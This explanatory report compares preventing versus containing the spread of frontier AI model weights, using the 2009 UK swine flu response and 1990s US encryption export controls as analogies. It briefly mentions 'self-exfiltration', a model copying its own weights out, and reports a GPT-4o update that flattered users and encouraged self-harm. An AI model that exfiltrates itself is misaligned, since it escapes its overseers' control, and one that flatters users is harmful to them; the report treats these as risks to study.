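# Containment versus prevention of spread for frontier AI model weights

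## What model weights are and how their spread is limited

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers that training adjusts over a great many examples. A large language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by doing a very large amount of arithmetic, and the weights are the constants in that arithmetic. They are stored in ordinary data files. Anyone with the files, a modest amount of code and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission.

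Developers and governments have reasons to limit who holds the weights of "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. Skill in biology or programming makes such a model worth paying for, but it may also help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. One strategy is to stop copies from getting out. Another is to accept that copies will get out, or already have, and to limit how far they spread and what people do with them.

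The weights file gets this attention because it holds the result of expensive training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure of the calculations that use the weights), which the thief might infer from the weights.

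A holder can also change the model. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, points out that customising a trained model typically takes far less skill and computing power than training one. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new examples, can remove the developer's safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning.

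### The size of the files

The files are large but manageable. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open-weight models (those anyone may download) at around 1 terabyte (TB) each. Some are now larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 TB, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

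Quantisation, which stores each weight at lower precision, makes Kimi K3 much smaller. NVIDIA lists the model's weights as four-bit. At sixteen bits each, its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5.6 TB. At four bits they take up 1.4 TB, and the rest of the 1.56 TB is presumably overhead and parts that Moonshot left at higher precision. For a model from Moonshot's previous generation with about a trillion weights, Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured 958.52 GB. Kimi K2 Thinking, a later model with nearly the same number of weights, was released at four bits and takes up 554 GB. Quantisation also changes the file's fingerprint, so a hosting site that searches for exact copies will miss a quantised one.

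RAND considers the size of model weights an advantage for defenders, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block. This applies when a thief has to get the file past a monitored network. Once the file is outside, its size is not much of an obstacle, because 1 TB takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit office line.

### Training and inference

Producing a model's weights is far harder than using them. Training GPT-4 took around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* These chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most AI work. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection used about 10,500 newer GPUs for four weeks on reinforcement learning alone for its open-weight model, Beam. In this stage, a model attempts tasks and training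 strengthens whatever succeeded. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained on a smaller cluster of 2,048 GPUs, and *Dion3* (2026) uses the same cluster size in its own estimates of training time.

By a standard estimate, a training step takes $6NB$ operations, where $N$ is the number of weights active for each token and $B$ is the number of tokens in the step. (A token is a word or part of one, and many large models use only some of their weights to process each token.) Beam has 23.4 billion active weights and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in its first stage, which comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Running a finished model, called inference, takes only about $2N$ operations per token because it omits the pass that computes how to correct each weight. A thousand-token answer therefore takes about $5 \times 10^{13}$ operations, and Beam could generate roughly 70 billion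 such answers with the operations used in that first stage of training.

A holder needs chips with enough memory to hold all the weights at once. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) describes running Kimi K2 Thinking on eight GPUs, but the test found no load at which it answered on time. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-397B, met 97.2% of its deadlines on four GPUs at a rate of one call every fifty seconds. Neither result is an upper limit, but they suggest that a handful of chips can serve one person or a small group, while serving a large public takes a data centre.

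This can support opposite conclusions. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats releasing weights as less than a large-scale spread of capability, because running them at scale takes specialised computing that most actors cannot afford and that gives authorities a place to intervene. Barnett argues that if a few GPUs can run a dangerous model, containing it means extending controls to hardware of that size, which is much harder than restricting training. Which of them is right depends on the harm. Getting advice on a pathogen may take only a few thousand answers, but running ten thousand automated hackers in parallel takes a data centre. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* suggests that if performance comes to depend on more computing per request, each copy will cost more to run and securing models may matter somewhat less.

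### Four routes by which a capability spreads

A capability can spread when someone steals the weights file, when someone entitled to hold the file leaks it, when the developer publishes it, or when someone who never had it re-creates the capability.

Theft is hard to rule out partly because there is always more than one copy of the weights. Barnett notes that ordinary training puts instances of them on many chips and saves numerous intermediate versions. Nobody yet knows how to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone. The thief might be a criminal, an employee or a foreign intelligence service, and RAND's security levels grade defences by the attacker they can withstand. Safety researchers add the possibility of "self-exfiltration", in which a future model copies its own weights out.

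In a leak, someone with legitimate access to the weights shares them without permission. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in violation of the terms, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*. RAND wrote in 2024 that it knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

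A developer that chooses to publish a model's weights cannot take them back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it published the weights. That model has over 3 million downloads a month, and existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it. Access to models ranges from internal use only, through paid interfaces, to free download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the qualitative break at the download, because until then the developer can still update filters, cut off accounts or shut the system down. Others pick up published weights quickly. On the day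 Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already selling access to the model.

Distillation is one form of re-creation, which leaves the original file where it was. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee that it means prompting one model and training another on its outputs. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million such interactions, through more than 24,000 accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That is about 670 interactions per account, which a busy programmer might reach legitimately, so the accounts may look suspicious only in aggregate. A White House memo quoted by Defense One (2026) acknowledges that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original, though they can look comparable on selected benchmarks. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites Anthropic's observation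 that distilling at scale still takes substantial computing power.

The other form of re-creation is independent training, which is getting easier. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a run that needs 25,000 chips today would need about 2,800 at the slow rate and seven at the fast rate. The fast rate is not a safe basis for planning, but even the slow rate leads to a cluster not much bigger than DeepSeek's. Know-how also helps, and it spreads more easily than a terabyte of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that a person can pass on in a few lines of code or a brief conversation. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.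 Those figures are old, but they suggest that the capabilities of even a perfectly guarded model may stay exclusive for months rather than decades.

Securing the weights file protects only against theft and leaks. A developer with flawless security can still choose to publish the weights, and a competitor can still distil the model or train its own. Blocking those routes requires rules on release, checks on who uses the model's interface, secrecy about methods and control over chips.

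### Prevention, containment and adaptation

Prevention covers measures to stop any unauthorised party from obtaining a copy of the weights or an equivalent model. RAND gives the example of a developer putting the weights behind an interface that resists copying, since most people who work with a model do not need to read the full file.

Containment measures limit how many copies exist, who holds them or how they are used after the weights have spread. The simplest example is a takedown, in which a hosting site such as Hugging Face removes the file. But NTIA notes that people who have already downloaded the weights can share them by other means. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. Size also affects containment, because large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data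 centres, which can serve as chokepoints that many copies or users must pass through.

Adaptation reduces harm however far a model's weights have spread. When a software company patches the flaws a model can find, the patch works equally well against someone who stole the model, someone who pays to use it and someone who downloaded it for free. According to Zhang's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report lists a related idea, "societal resilience", as a layer of protection alongside training, deployment and monitoring.

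Some of the literature uses "containment" differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies. It took the term "containment measures" from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues and used it for information security against theft or self-exfiltration. In this report, such security counts as prevention, and containment always presupposes that a copy or an equivalent has got out.

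The three strategies form a sequence, though they overlap in practice. Prevention applies before the first copy escapes, containment applies between that escape and general availability, and adaptation is what remains when anyone can have the model. If a foreign agency steals a model and keeps it to itself, for example, prevention has failed against the agency but still works against everyone else, and containment means keeping the agency's copy from spreading further. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread while only a limited group holds the weights, though verifying that nobody had made more copies would be extremely difficult. Meanwhile, defenders can patch their systems, and could have started before the theft. Some measures are designed to span two stages. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists models that run only on specific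 hardware, a restriction that the developer has to build in beforehand and that takes effect after a leak. Once the developer has made a model public, securing particular copies has no value, as RAND says, so prevention ends for that model but remains useful for the next one.

### Two targets and a question

People may want to limit spread to preserve a technological lead or to keep dangerous capabilities hard to acquire. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that leaked know-how could undermine either aim.

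If the worry is that any model above a certain level of skill in virology could help a terrorist, the aim is to keep that fixed level of capability from everyone. All four routes matter, and a two-year-old model above the level is as bad as a new one. Any substitute, meaning another model good enough for the same task, counts as a failure. Prevention gets harder over time because the level stays the same while the cost of reaching it falls. NTIA's idea of marginal risk, the risk a new release would add to that from models already public, fits this target well.

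If a government instead wants its own companies to stay ahead of a rival country's, it needs to keep the newest model from that rival. An old model can leak without much loss, and a developer that loses its lead can try to regain it by training a better model. If the rival steals the newest model and never releases it, the government has almost completely failed. The theft is also bad for the person worried about virology, but it adds only one holder, which probably has little wish to arm terrorists. Publishing last year's model would do little harm to the government's lead but would be much worse for that person, because anyone could then get it.

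Effort is limited with either target, and the choice is seldom all or nothing. Whether additional effort does more in containment than in prevention depends on who holds the weights, when the effort is made and what burden it imposes. An intelligence service with its own data centres loses nothing when Hugging Face deletes a file, while a hobbyist who rents chips by the hour depends on both the hosting site and the cloud provider. Timing matters because containment can do little until a copy exists, and may have little effect once thousands do. The burden could be wide, since Barnett thinks containing a catastrophically dangerous model would require governments to consolidate and monitor even the small clusters able to run it, which would affect many people who had never used the model.

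## The 2009 influenza pandemic and how copying a file differs

On 2 July 2009, the United Kingdom decided to stop chasing individual cases of a new strain of H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, and concentrate on treating whoever caught it. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review commissioned by the four UK governments, drew on over 700 documents and almost 100 interviews. Some of what went wrong could easily happen again with leaked model weights, especially the trouble officials had in recognising when to switch. But a file differs from a virus in ways that change which measures work.

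### From containment to treatment

Government planners had concluded by 2007 that they could not keep a pandemic out of the UK. HPA (2010), a commentary by the Health Protection Agency, which led the response in England, quotes their modelling, in which restrictions on all travel to the UK would delay a virus by one or two weeks if they were 90% effective and by about two months if they were 99.9% effective. Keeping the virus out would have been the counterpart of prevention for model weights. The planners had given up on it before the 2009 pandemic began, so the decision of July 2009 was a move from containment to adaptation.

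Containment began on 27 April, when laboratories confirmed the first two UK cases. Health workers took swabs from people with symptoms who had been to an affected country or met a known case, advised them to stay at home and gave them antiviral drugs. They traced each patient's close contacts and offered them the same drugs as a precaution. They advised schools with a confirmed case to close, generally for a week, and in some schools offered the drugs to every pupil. Early reports from Mexico suggested a severe illness with a high death rate, and a vaccine was at least six months away. According to the Health Protection Agency (2010), the aim was to slow the virus and use the time to study it and prepare.

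HPA staff also met every direct flight from Mexico until 19 May. Hine thought this reassured people but had no real public health benefit. Nobody was meeting flights from the United States, which by early May was reporting more cases than Mexico. Inglis, Bagnall and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the effect of influenza A(H1N1)pdm09*, counted 27 travel-related cases in the West Midlands during containment. Thirteen of those patients had been to the United States and three to Mexico.

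The whole response cost £587 million, of which £505 million went on vaccine, antivirals and other medicines. Hine's accounts do not list containment separately, but its main cost was probably staff time. The HPA had to build the system from scratch, its staff worked heavy overtime for months, and other health protection work suffered. In the West Midlands, laboratories tested 8,524 specimens and reported 81% of the results between 10 June and 2 July. Sixty-five of the region's schools closed at some point, about a third of them for operational reasons such as staff absence.

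On 6 May ministers had agreed to continue containment until at least one of three conditions held: clear evidence of sustained transmission in the community, robust evidence that the disease was no worse than seasonal flu, or so many confirmed cases that they overwhelmed the health service. These are different reasons to stop. Containment may no longer work, it may not be worth the trouble, or there may be too few people to carry it out.

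The HPA instead described a ceiling of 3,000 cases, which the authorities later raised to 5,000, and wrote that no triggers for ending containment had existed. It may have meant that the pre-pandemic plans contained none. Either way, "sustained community transmission" had no national or international definition, so the most important of the three conditions was hard to apply.

Evidence of wider spread built up over several weeks. Family doctors who sampled their patients for surveillance began to report isolated cases in May, and by early June experienced local staff thought the virus was circulating generally. An HPA investigation in the West Midlands, sent to the government's scientific advisers on 15 June, concluded that the virus was spreading outside schools. Of the cases there with a known date of onset, 56% had neither travelled nor met a known case in the week before they fell ill.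 The national count of confirmed cases rose from 1,000 on 13 June to 7,447 on 2 July, doubling about every six and a half days.

Ministers had been slowly loosening the policy in the meantime. On 19 May the HPA advised them to give preventive drugs only to the closest contacts in schools, partly because healthy children were having side effects. Ministers agreed on 10 June. On 24 June the Department of Health let "hot spots" diagnose patients without a laboratory test and trace fewer contacts. On 2 July the health secretary, Andy Burnham, ended contact tracing everywhere in a speech to Parliament, published as the Department of Health's *SoS Oral Statement on Swine Flu* (2009). He warned that on the current trend there could be over 100,000 new cases a day by the end of August. This did not happen, because the first wave peaked in late July and fell rapidly when schools broke up for the summer.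 But the decision didn't depend on that projection. If cases double every week, so does the tracers' work, and a few more weeks of growth would have overwhelmed them.

Hine judged the overall UK response to be proportionate and effective. She was more critical of containment, which lasted longer and used more resources than the people running it had expected. She also thought the name was misleading, because nobody involved believed they could stop the virus from spreading. She recommended clearer triggers that local areas could apply at different times, because a single national policy had been too slow for Birmingham and might have been too early for places with hardly any cases. Australia's experience supports this recommendation. The state of Victoria left its "Contain" phase on 3 June, after only twelve days, while the rest of the country stayed in it, according to *The Spread of Influenza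 A(H1N1)pdm09 in Victorian School Children in 2009*. Investigating every suspected case there had become unsustainable.

Containment seems to have worked within households. *Use of Antiviral Drugs to Reduce Household Transmission of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009*, which followed early UK patients and their contacts, found that prompt treatment and preventive drugs protected the people living with a patient. For the country as a whole, RUSI's *Time to reflect* cites a Department of Health estimate that containment delayed the rise in cases by three to four weeks. Hine thought containment may have slowed the initial spread but that nobody could show this definitively. That seems the safer conclusion, since there was no comparison with a Britain that had not tried containment. If the department was right, the delay may have mattered more than its length suggests, because it pushed the wave towards the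 school holidays. It was still far too short to last until a vaccine was available. The first patients were vaccinated on 21 October, in the middle of the second wave.

Some of Hine's contributors also said that containment could last until July only because the virus was mild. A more dangerous virus would have filled the hospitals, and the staff tracing contacts would have had to treat patients instead. A leak of weights could cause a similar staff shortage if the engineers best able to track down copies also have to patch the systems under attack.

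### Why tracing and isolation sometimes work

The basic reproduction number, $R_0$, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. $R$ is the same average with immunity and countermeasures taken into account. With an $R$ of 1.4, a hundred cases lead to 140 and then 196, while with an $R$ of 0.7 they lead to 70 and then 49, and the outbreak eventually ends. Tracing and isolation can end an outbreak only if they push $R$ below 1. If they lower it from 1.8 to 1.4, the epidemic still happens, but later.

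Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when isolation can do this. Besides $R_0$, the answer depends on $\theta$, the share of transmission that happens before the infected person has symptoms, or from people who never develop any. Health workers who wait for symptoms can only prevent the rest, which is $1-\theta$. If they prevent a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that, then

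$$R = R_0\,[1-\varepsilon(1-\theta)].$$

Perfect isolation means $\varepsilon = 1$, which leaves $R = R_0\theta$. Even then, isolation works only when $\theta < 1/R_0$, meaning that each person infects fewer than one other before falling ill.

SARS, which spread to several countries in 2003, met this condition easily. Fraser and colleagues put its $R_0$ in Hong Kong at 2 to 4 and its $\theta$ below 11%, so perfect isolation would have brought $R$ down to 0.44 or less. For pandemic influenza they estimated a $\theta$ of 30% to 50%. At 50%, even perfect isolation cannot by itself stop a strain with an $R_0$ of 2 or more.

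Contact tracing helps because it finds people whom a patient infected before anyone noticed the illness. But tracers have to reach those people before they infect others, and with influenza the average gap between one infection and the next is only about three days. In the model, any delay in isolating people has the same effect as a higher $\theta$.

The 2009 strain was not especially transmissible. Inglis and colleagues estimated an $R_0$ of about 1.4 for the West Midlands. Containment was in force at the time, so the figure without any measures may have been higher. At 1.4, $1/R_0$ is 0.71, which is well above even the pessimistic estimate of $\theta$. Perfect isolation of people with symptoms would then have stopped the outbreak, and so would preventing 57% of their transmission, since $(1-1/1.4)/(1-0.5) \approx 0.57$. The HPA presumably prevented much less than that. More than half the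 confirmed cases in the region had no known source, and many infected people had such mild symptoms that they never saw a doctor. Early transmission made containment difficult, but containment probably failed in 2009 because too many cases went undetected.

Early detection makes a great difference to containment. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* simulated an influenza virus escaping from a laboratory. For values of $R_0$ below 1.5, the chance of an epidemic was under 10%, mostly because the escape might go unnoticed. When officials detected it in time, they almost always contained it, typically after three infections. The simulated response was harsh, with 90% of schools within 30 km closed for three weeks. Still, officials can contain a virus about as transmissible as the one that overwhelmed the West Midlands if they detect it at the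 third case. By the time anyone identified H1N1 in 2009, it had already spread widely.

*Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "control": eliminating a disease from an area, keeping $R$ below 1, and keeping the number of severe cases manageable. Eliminating a leaked file would mean destroying every copy, which nobody could verify. Keeping severe cases manageable corresponds to adaptation. Keeping $R$ below 1 is not quite the right target for containing a file, as a worked example shows, though it is the obvious one of the three.

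### A leaked file treated as an outbreak

The numbers in this example are invented, purely for illustration. Suppose someone leaks a weights file privately, and each holder passes it to a random number of new people, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5. That mean plays the part of $R$. A chain of copying that starts with one holder dies out only if the chain started by each recipient also dies out, so the probability $q$ of dying out satisfies

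$$q = e^{1.5(q-1)}.$$

The solution below 1 is about 0.42, so a single leak has about a 42% chance of dying out without anyone intervening. About 22% of the time the first holder gives the file to nobody, and the chains that do die out reach fewer than three holders on average, counting the first. Thompson and colleagues stress that chance fade-out is different from control, and the difference matters once there are more leaks. If ten people hold the file at the start, the probability that all ten chains die out is $q^{10}$, or roughly one in 6,000. To stop the growth reliably, someone has to prevent more than a third of the transfers, which would bring the mean below 1.

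If each holder has an independent 1% chance of posting the file publicly, the probability that nobody posts it is $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37, with 100 holders and 0.007 with 500. These probabilities don't depend on how the holders got the file or whether they are still passing it on.

Combining the two shows why $R$ is a poor target. Suppose there are ten holders at the start and containment cuts the mean number of onward transfers from 1.5 to 0.9. For influenza that would be a success, because the chains are now certain to die out, after reaching 100 people on average. But the probability $g$ that one chain ends without a public post satisfies $g = 0.99\,e^{0.9(g-1)}$, which gives $g \approx 0.927$. For ten chains the probability of no post is about 0.47, so the file is still slightly more likely than not to become public. If containment cuts the mean to 0.5, the average total falls to 20 people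 and the chance of a post to about 18%. With a file, the risk depends on the total number of people who ever hold it, and that total can get quite large when $R$ is just below 1.

Real holders would not act independently of one another, although the example assumes they do. Ten engineers who all fear for their jobs may all keep the weights to themselves, while at least one of ten members of a file-sharing forum would probably share them. The outcome is therefore closer to all or nothing than in the example, and who the holders are may matter as much as how many there are.

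### Differences that work against containment

**One post can reach anyone online.** People with influenza can infect only those they come near. Thompson and colleagues note that a small share of infected people often causes most of the infections, but even those people are limited by how many others they meet. Someone who uploads a file doesn't have to meet the people who download it. An average such as $R$ is of little use when ninety-nine holders pass the file to a friend or two and the hundredth posts it publicly. Meta's LLaMA went from restricted access to public posts within a week. At least a public post is easy to recognise. Anyone can check whether a file is available for download, whereas British officials spent weeks arguing over whether community transmission of influenza had begun.

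**Copies do not recover, decay or confer immunity.** Most swine flu patients recovered within a week, so a patient who stayed at home that long was no longer a danger to others. Someone who has kept a file quietly for three years can still post it tomorrow. If the 1% in the example is a yearly chance, then 100 people who hold a file for five years create the same risk as 500 who hold it for one. Epidemics also slow down as they run out of people to infect, but people who already have a copy of a file do not shield anyone else from getting one. The nearest thing to immunity is adaptation, such as patching software, but that does not slow the copying.

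**Dormant copies are invisible.** The symptoms of a leaked file would be events that outsiders can see, such as a public post, an offer for sale or an attack that investigators trace to the model. Copying the file onto a friend's disk produces none of these, so in the terms Fraser and colleagues use, $\theta$ is close to 1. Their condition for control then becomes $R_0 < 1$, so a response triggered by visible signs can stop only the leaks that would have died out anyway. Mass testing partly solved this problem for COVID-19 by finding infected people without symptoms. A hosting site can likewise scan what its users upload, but no one can scan disks in private homes. After the first wave of swine flu, the Health Protection Agency could use blood samples to estimate how many people had been infected, but nobody could run such a survey for a file.

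**Competitors can build an equivalent model.** In the simulated laboratory escape, containing the first few cases ended the outbreak. But a developer that somehow recovered every copy of its weights would gain only the time until a competitor distilled the model or trained one just as good. If open-weight models are still 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, perfect containment might gain the developer less than a year, and a leak discovered six months late might hardly be worth containing.

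### Differences that help containment

**Recipients choose to copy.** Unlike an influenza infection, each copy of a weights file results from someone's decision, which law can influence. A company with assets to lose will probably refuse a stolen model if using it could lead to prosecution, and an employee may hesitate to share one if doing so would end their career. In the example, deterring a little over a third of transfers is enough to stop the growth. Deterrence also makes holders less likely to post the file. If it lowers each holder's chance of posting from 1% to 0.2%, 500 holders are no more likely to result in a posting than 100 were before.

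Containment will help most between a private leak and the first public post, while the holders are few and many of them can be identified. It will do little against anonymous enthusiasts or people in countries that refuse to cooperate. Containment is easier when a file spreads only if people choose to copy it, but people may also go looking for a famous file, whereas they avoid a virus. A model able to copy itself would remove much of the advantage of spread depending on human choice.

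A weights file does nothing without GPUs, whereas a virus finds what it needs in the body of the person it infects. Authorities can therefore try to control use of a model even after they have lost control of copying, for example by requiring cloud companies to refuse customers who want to run it. They can still do this after someone posts the weights publicly, when deterring individual holders is no longer much use. But the need for GPUs doesn't prevent the post, because someone without them can still upload the file for people who have them. Controlling use also gets harder as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models get better.

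**A file becomes obsolete.** This helps a government trying to preserve a technological lead, but not someone trying to keep a fixed capability out of reach. In 2009, a delay of three or four weeks was a small part of the wait for a vaccine, but nine months is a large part of a frontier model's useful life. Delaying a leaked model for that long may therefore help the government almost as much as stopping it permanently.

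**A state that steals model weights has reason to keep its copy secret.** Publishing the weights would give the capability to its own rivals and reveal the theft. An intelligence service is therefore likely to pass the file to very few people, and the file's $R$ may be close to zero even if the victim does nothing. That limits the number of holders, but it does not help a government whose main aim was to keep the weights from that state. The service's contractors may also guard the file less carefully than the developer did, and a second thief might be less secretive. Secrecy may also prevent the victim from ever learning of the theft.

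## The American export controls on encryption software

For most of the 1990s the United States tried to stop strong encryption software from leaving the country. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and until the 1970s it was used almost entirely by governments and armies. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from an advocacy group that favours strong encryption, dates the change to 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method for strangers to communicate secretly. The government kept the new software on its list of munitions, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. These controls are probably the closest precedent for a rule against spreading model weights, because they also applied to files that anyone could copy.

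### How the controls worked

Officials wanted to keep reading foreign communications. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals court ruling on the controls, quotes a State Department official who feared that encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets, terrorists and drug smugglers hide information. Americans could still send encrypted messages abroad, but not the tools for making them.

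The controls mainly limited the length of the key. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, and an eavesdropper with a fast enough computer can try them all. In 1994 the government generally refused licences for keys longer than 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion values. A computer that could try all of those in one second would need 18 hours for a 56-bit key and about $10^{19}$ years for a 128-bit key. A modest increase in key length can therefore prevent an intelligence agency from ever breaking, by trial and error, a product it could otherwise read at will.

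The 1996 rules counted posting encryption software on a website as exporting it, unless the poster took adequate precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. Printed source code was exempt. Other kinds of software were no longer controlled once they were publicly available or foreign suppliers already had them, but neither exception applied to encryption software. Sending an encryption program abroad without a licence was therefore still an offence, however widely the program had already spread.

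### PGP, a textbook and Snuffle

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. He said he would share it only with other Americans, but it quickly spread worldwide. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history by Jarvis and Martin that draws on interviews with officials and campaigners, reports that US Customs opened a formal investigation in 1993. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. A conviction might have deterred other Americans from releasing similar software, but it would not have recovered the copies already abroad.

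In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn tested the exemption for print by asking the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which has source code printed in it, and a disk holding the same code. Officials allowed the book's export but classed the disk as a munition. More than 1,500 copies of the book had already sold overseas, and any buyer could type the code in. The government evidently saw the problem, because in 1996 it reserved the right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan into a computer. Karn sued, and a judge in Washington dismissed his case as a political question.

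Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. He wrote Snuffle, a program that turns such a function into an encryption system. The source code filled less than four printed pages and left out the hash function. When he asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish it, officials told him he would need a licence for the code, an academic paper about it and a set of instructions in plain English. They exempted the paper three years later, after he sued.

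District judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. She ruled against a revised version of the scheme in 1997, and the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. The majority objected that officials had unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that courts could not review their decisions.

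The victory was narrow. The court later withdrew the opinion, according to the citation in IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, and a federal judge in Ohio had rejected a similar claim in 1998. The majority also declined to say whether its reasoning covered object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people don't normally read. Model weights are closer to object code than to source code, so a developer who wanted to publish weights without a licence probably couldn't rely much on Bernstein's case. However, a licensing rule for weights could easily repeat the procedural faults that the judges found.

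### How the government gave way

The government loosened the controls in stages, and at first it wanted access to encryption keys in return. In 1993 the Clinton administration had proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while federal agencies kept a copy of each key "in escrow", to release when a court ordered it. If buyers everywhere had accepted escrow, officials could have let strong encryption spread and still read the encrypted messages. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found that a user could keep Clipper's encryption while disabling the government's access. The administration then asked companies to build escrow into their own software, with private firms holding the keys, and used the export controls as leverage.

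In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption off the Munitions List and gave the licensing to the Commerce Department. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the department's Bureau of Export Administration, put the change into effect. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop escrow, and they had to show progress every six months to keep their licences. But the plan needed other countries to join. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. The administration dropped the escrow condition for 56-bit products in September 1998, and a year later it announced that it would lift nearly all the export limits.

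The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect that January, let companies sell products with keys of any length to non-government customers in most of the world. People who gave source code away only had to email the bureau a copy or its web address. The bureau also accepted that posting such code online did not in itself count as knowingly exporting it to a banned destination. In October, further rules from the bureau removed the distinction between government and private buyers for the European Union and eight other countries.

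In January 2000, most commercial products still needed a technical review before export, and companies needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments. The bureau kept its restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and noted that Serbia and Taliban-controlled parts of Afghanistan were under embargo. The government had mostly stopped trying to control anonymous downloaders, but it still regulated sellers and buyers it could identify.

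Foreign substitutes had been available for years by then. An American software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products in June 1993, against 133 American ones. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing such products in nearly 70 countries, and the products were on average as good as American ones. The trade group had an interest in reporting a high number, but nobody disputed that PGP was available abroad.

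Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people about why escrow failed, and most ranked pressure from industry as the main reason. Microsoft and the encryption company RSA had argued that foreigners would not buy American products with escrow built in. Stewart Baker, former general counsel of the National Security Agency, recalled that nobody looked at this claim very closely. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, thought that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy an American product than one the US government knew nothing about.

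The interviewees disagreed about how much the lawsuits affected policy. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's encryption committee, said the policy papers never mentioned them as material, while Richard George of the NSA thought they were the main reason escrow ended. The interviews don't establish why officials dropped the remaining export limits, because they concern escrow, which had collapsed by late 1997. The announcement of September 1999 came four months after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, and by then a majority of the House of Representatives (258 members) were sponsoring a bill to lift most of the controls. Either the ruling or the bill could have influenced the decision. The existence of foreign substitutes was evidently not enough on its own, since officials had known of them for at least six years. It seems to have affected policy only once large companies could show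 that they were losing sales to foreign products.

### What the controls achieved and what they cost

Anyone determined to have strong encryption could get it, so in that sense the controls failed early. But they kept it out of products that people used without thinking about encryption. According to Kehl and colleagues, companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Lotus often could not get licences to export strong encryption, so they weakened the encryption in their foreign versions or removed it. Making two versions was expensive, and many companies sold the weaker one in the United States too.

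PGP did little to fill the gap because it was hard to use. Baker said the NSA would gladly have left small companies alone if it could have kept every company with more than $10 million a year in revenue from writing encryption. It expected the small ones to make mistakes it could exploit. The large software companies were a chokepoint, and by controlling them the government probably delayed strong encryption in everyday products for several years. How much intelligence that produced is presumably still secret. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded in 1998 that the controls had had no discernible effect on national security, but it had little way of knowing what the NSA was reading.

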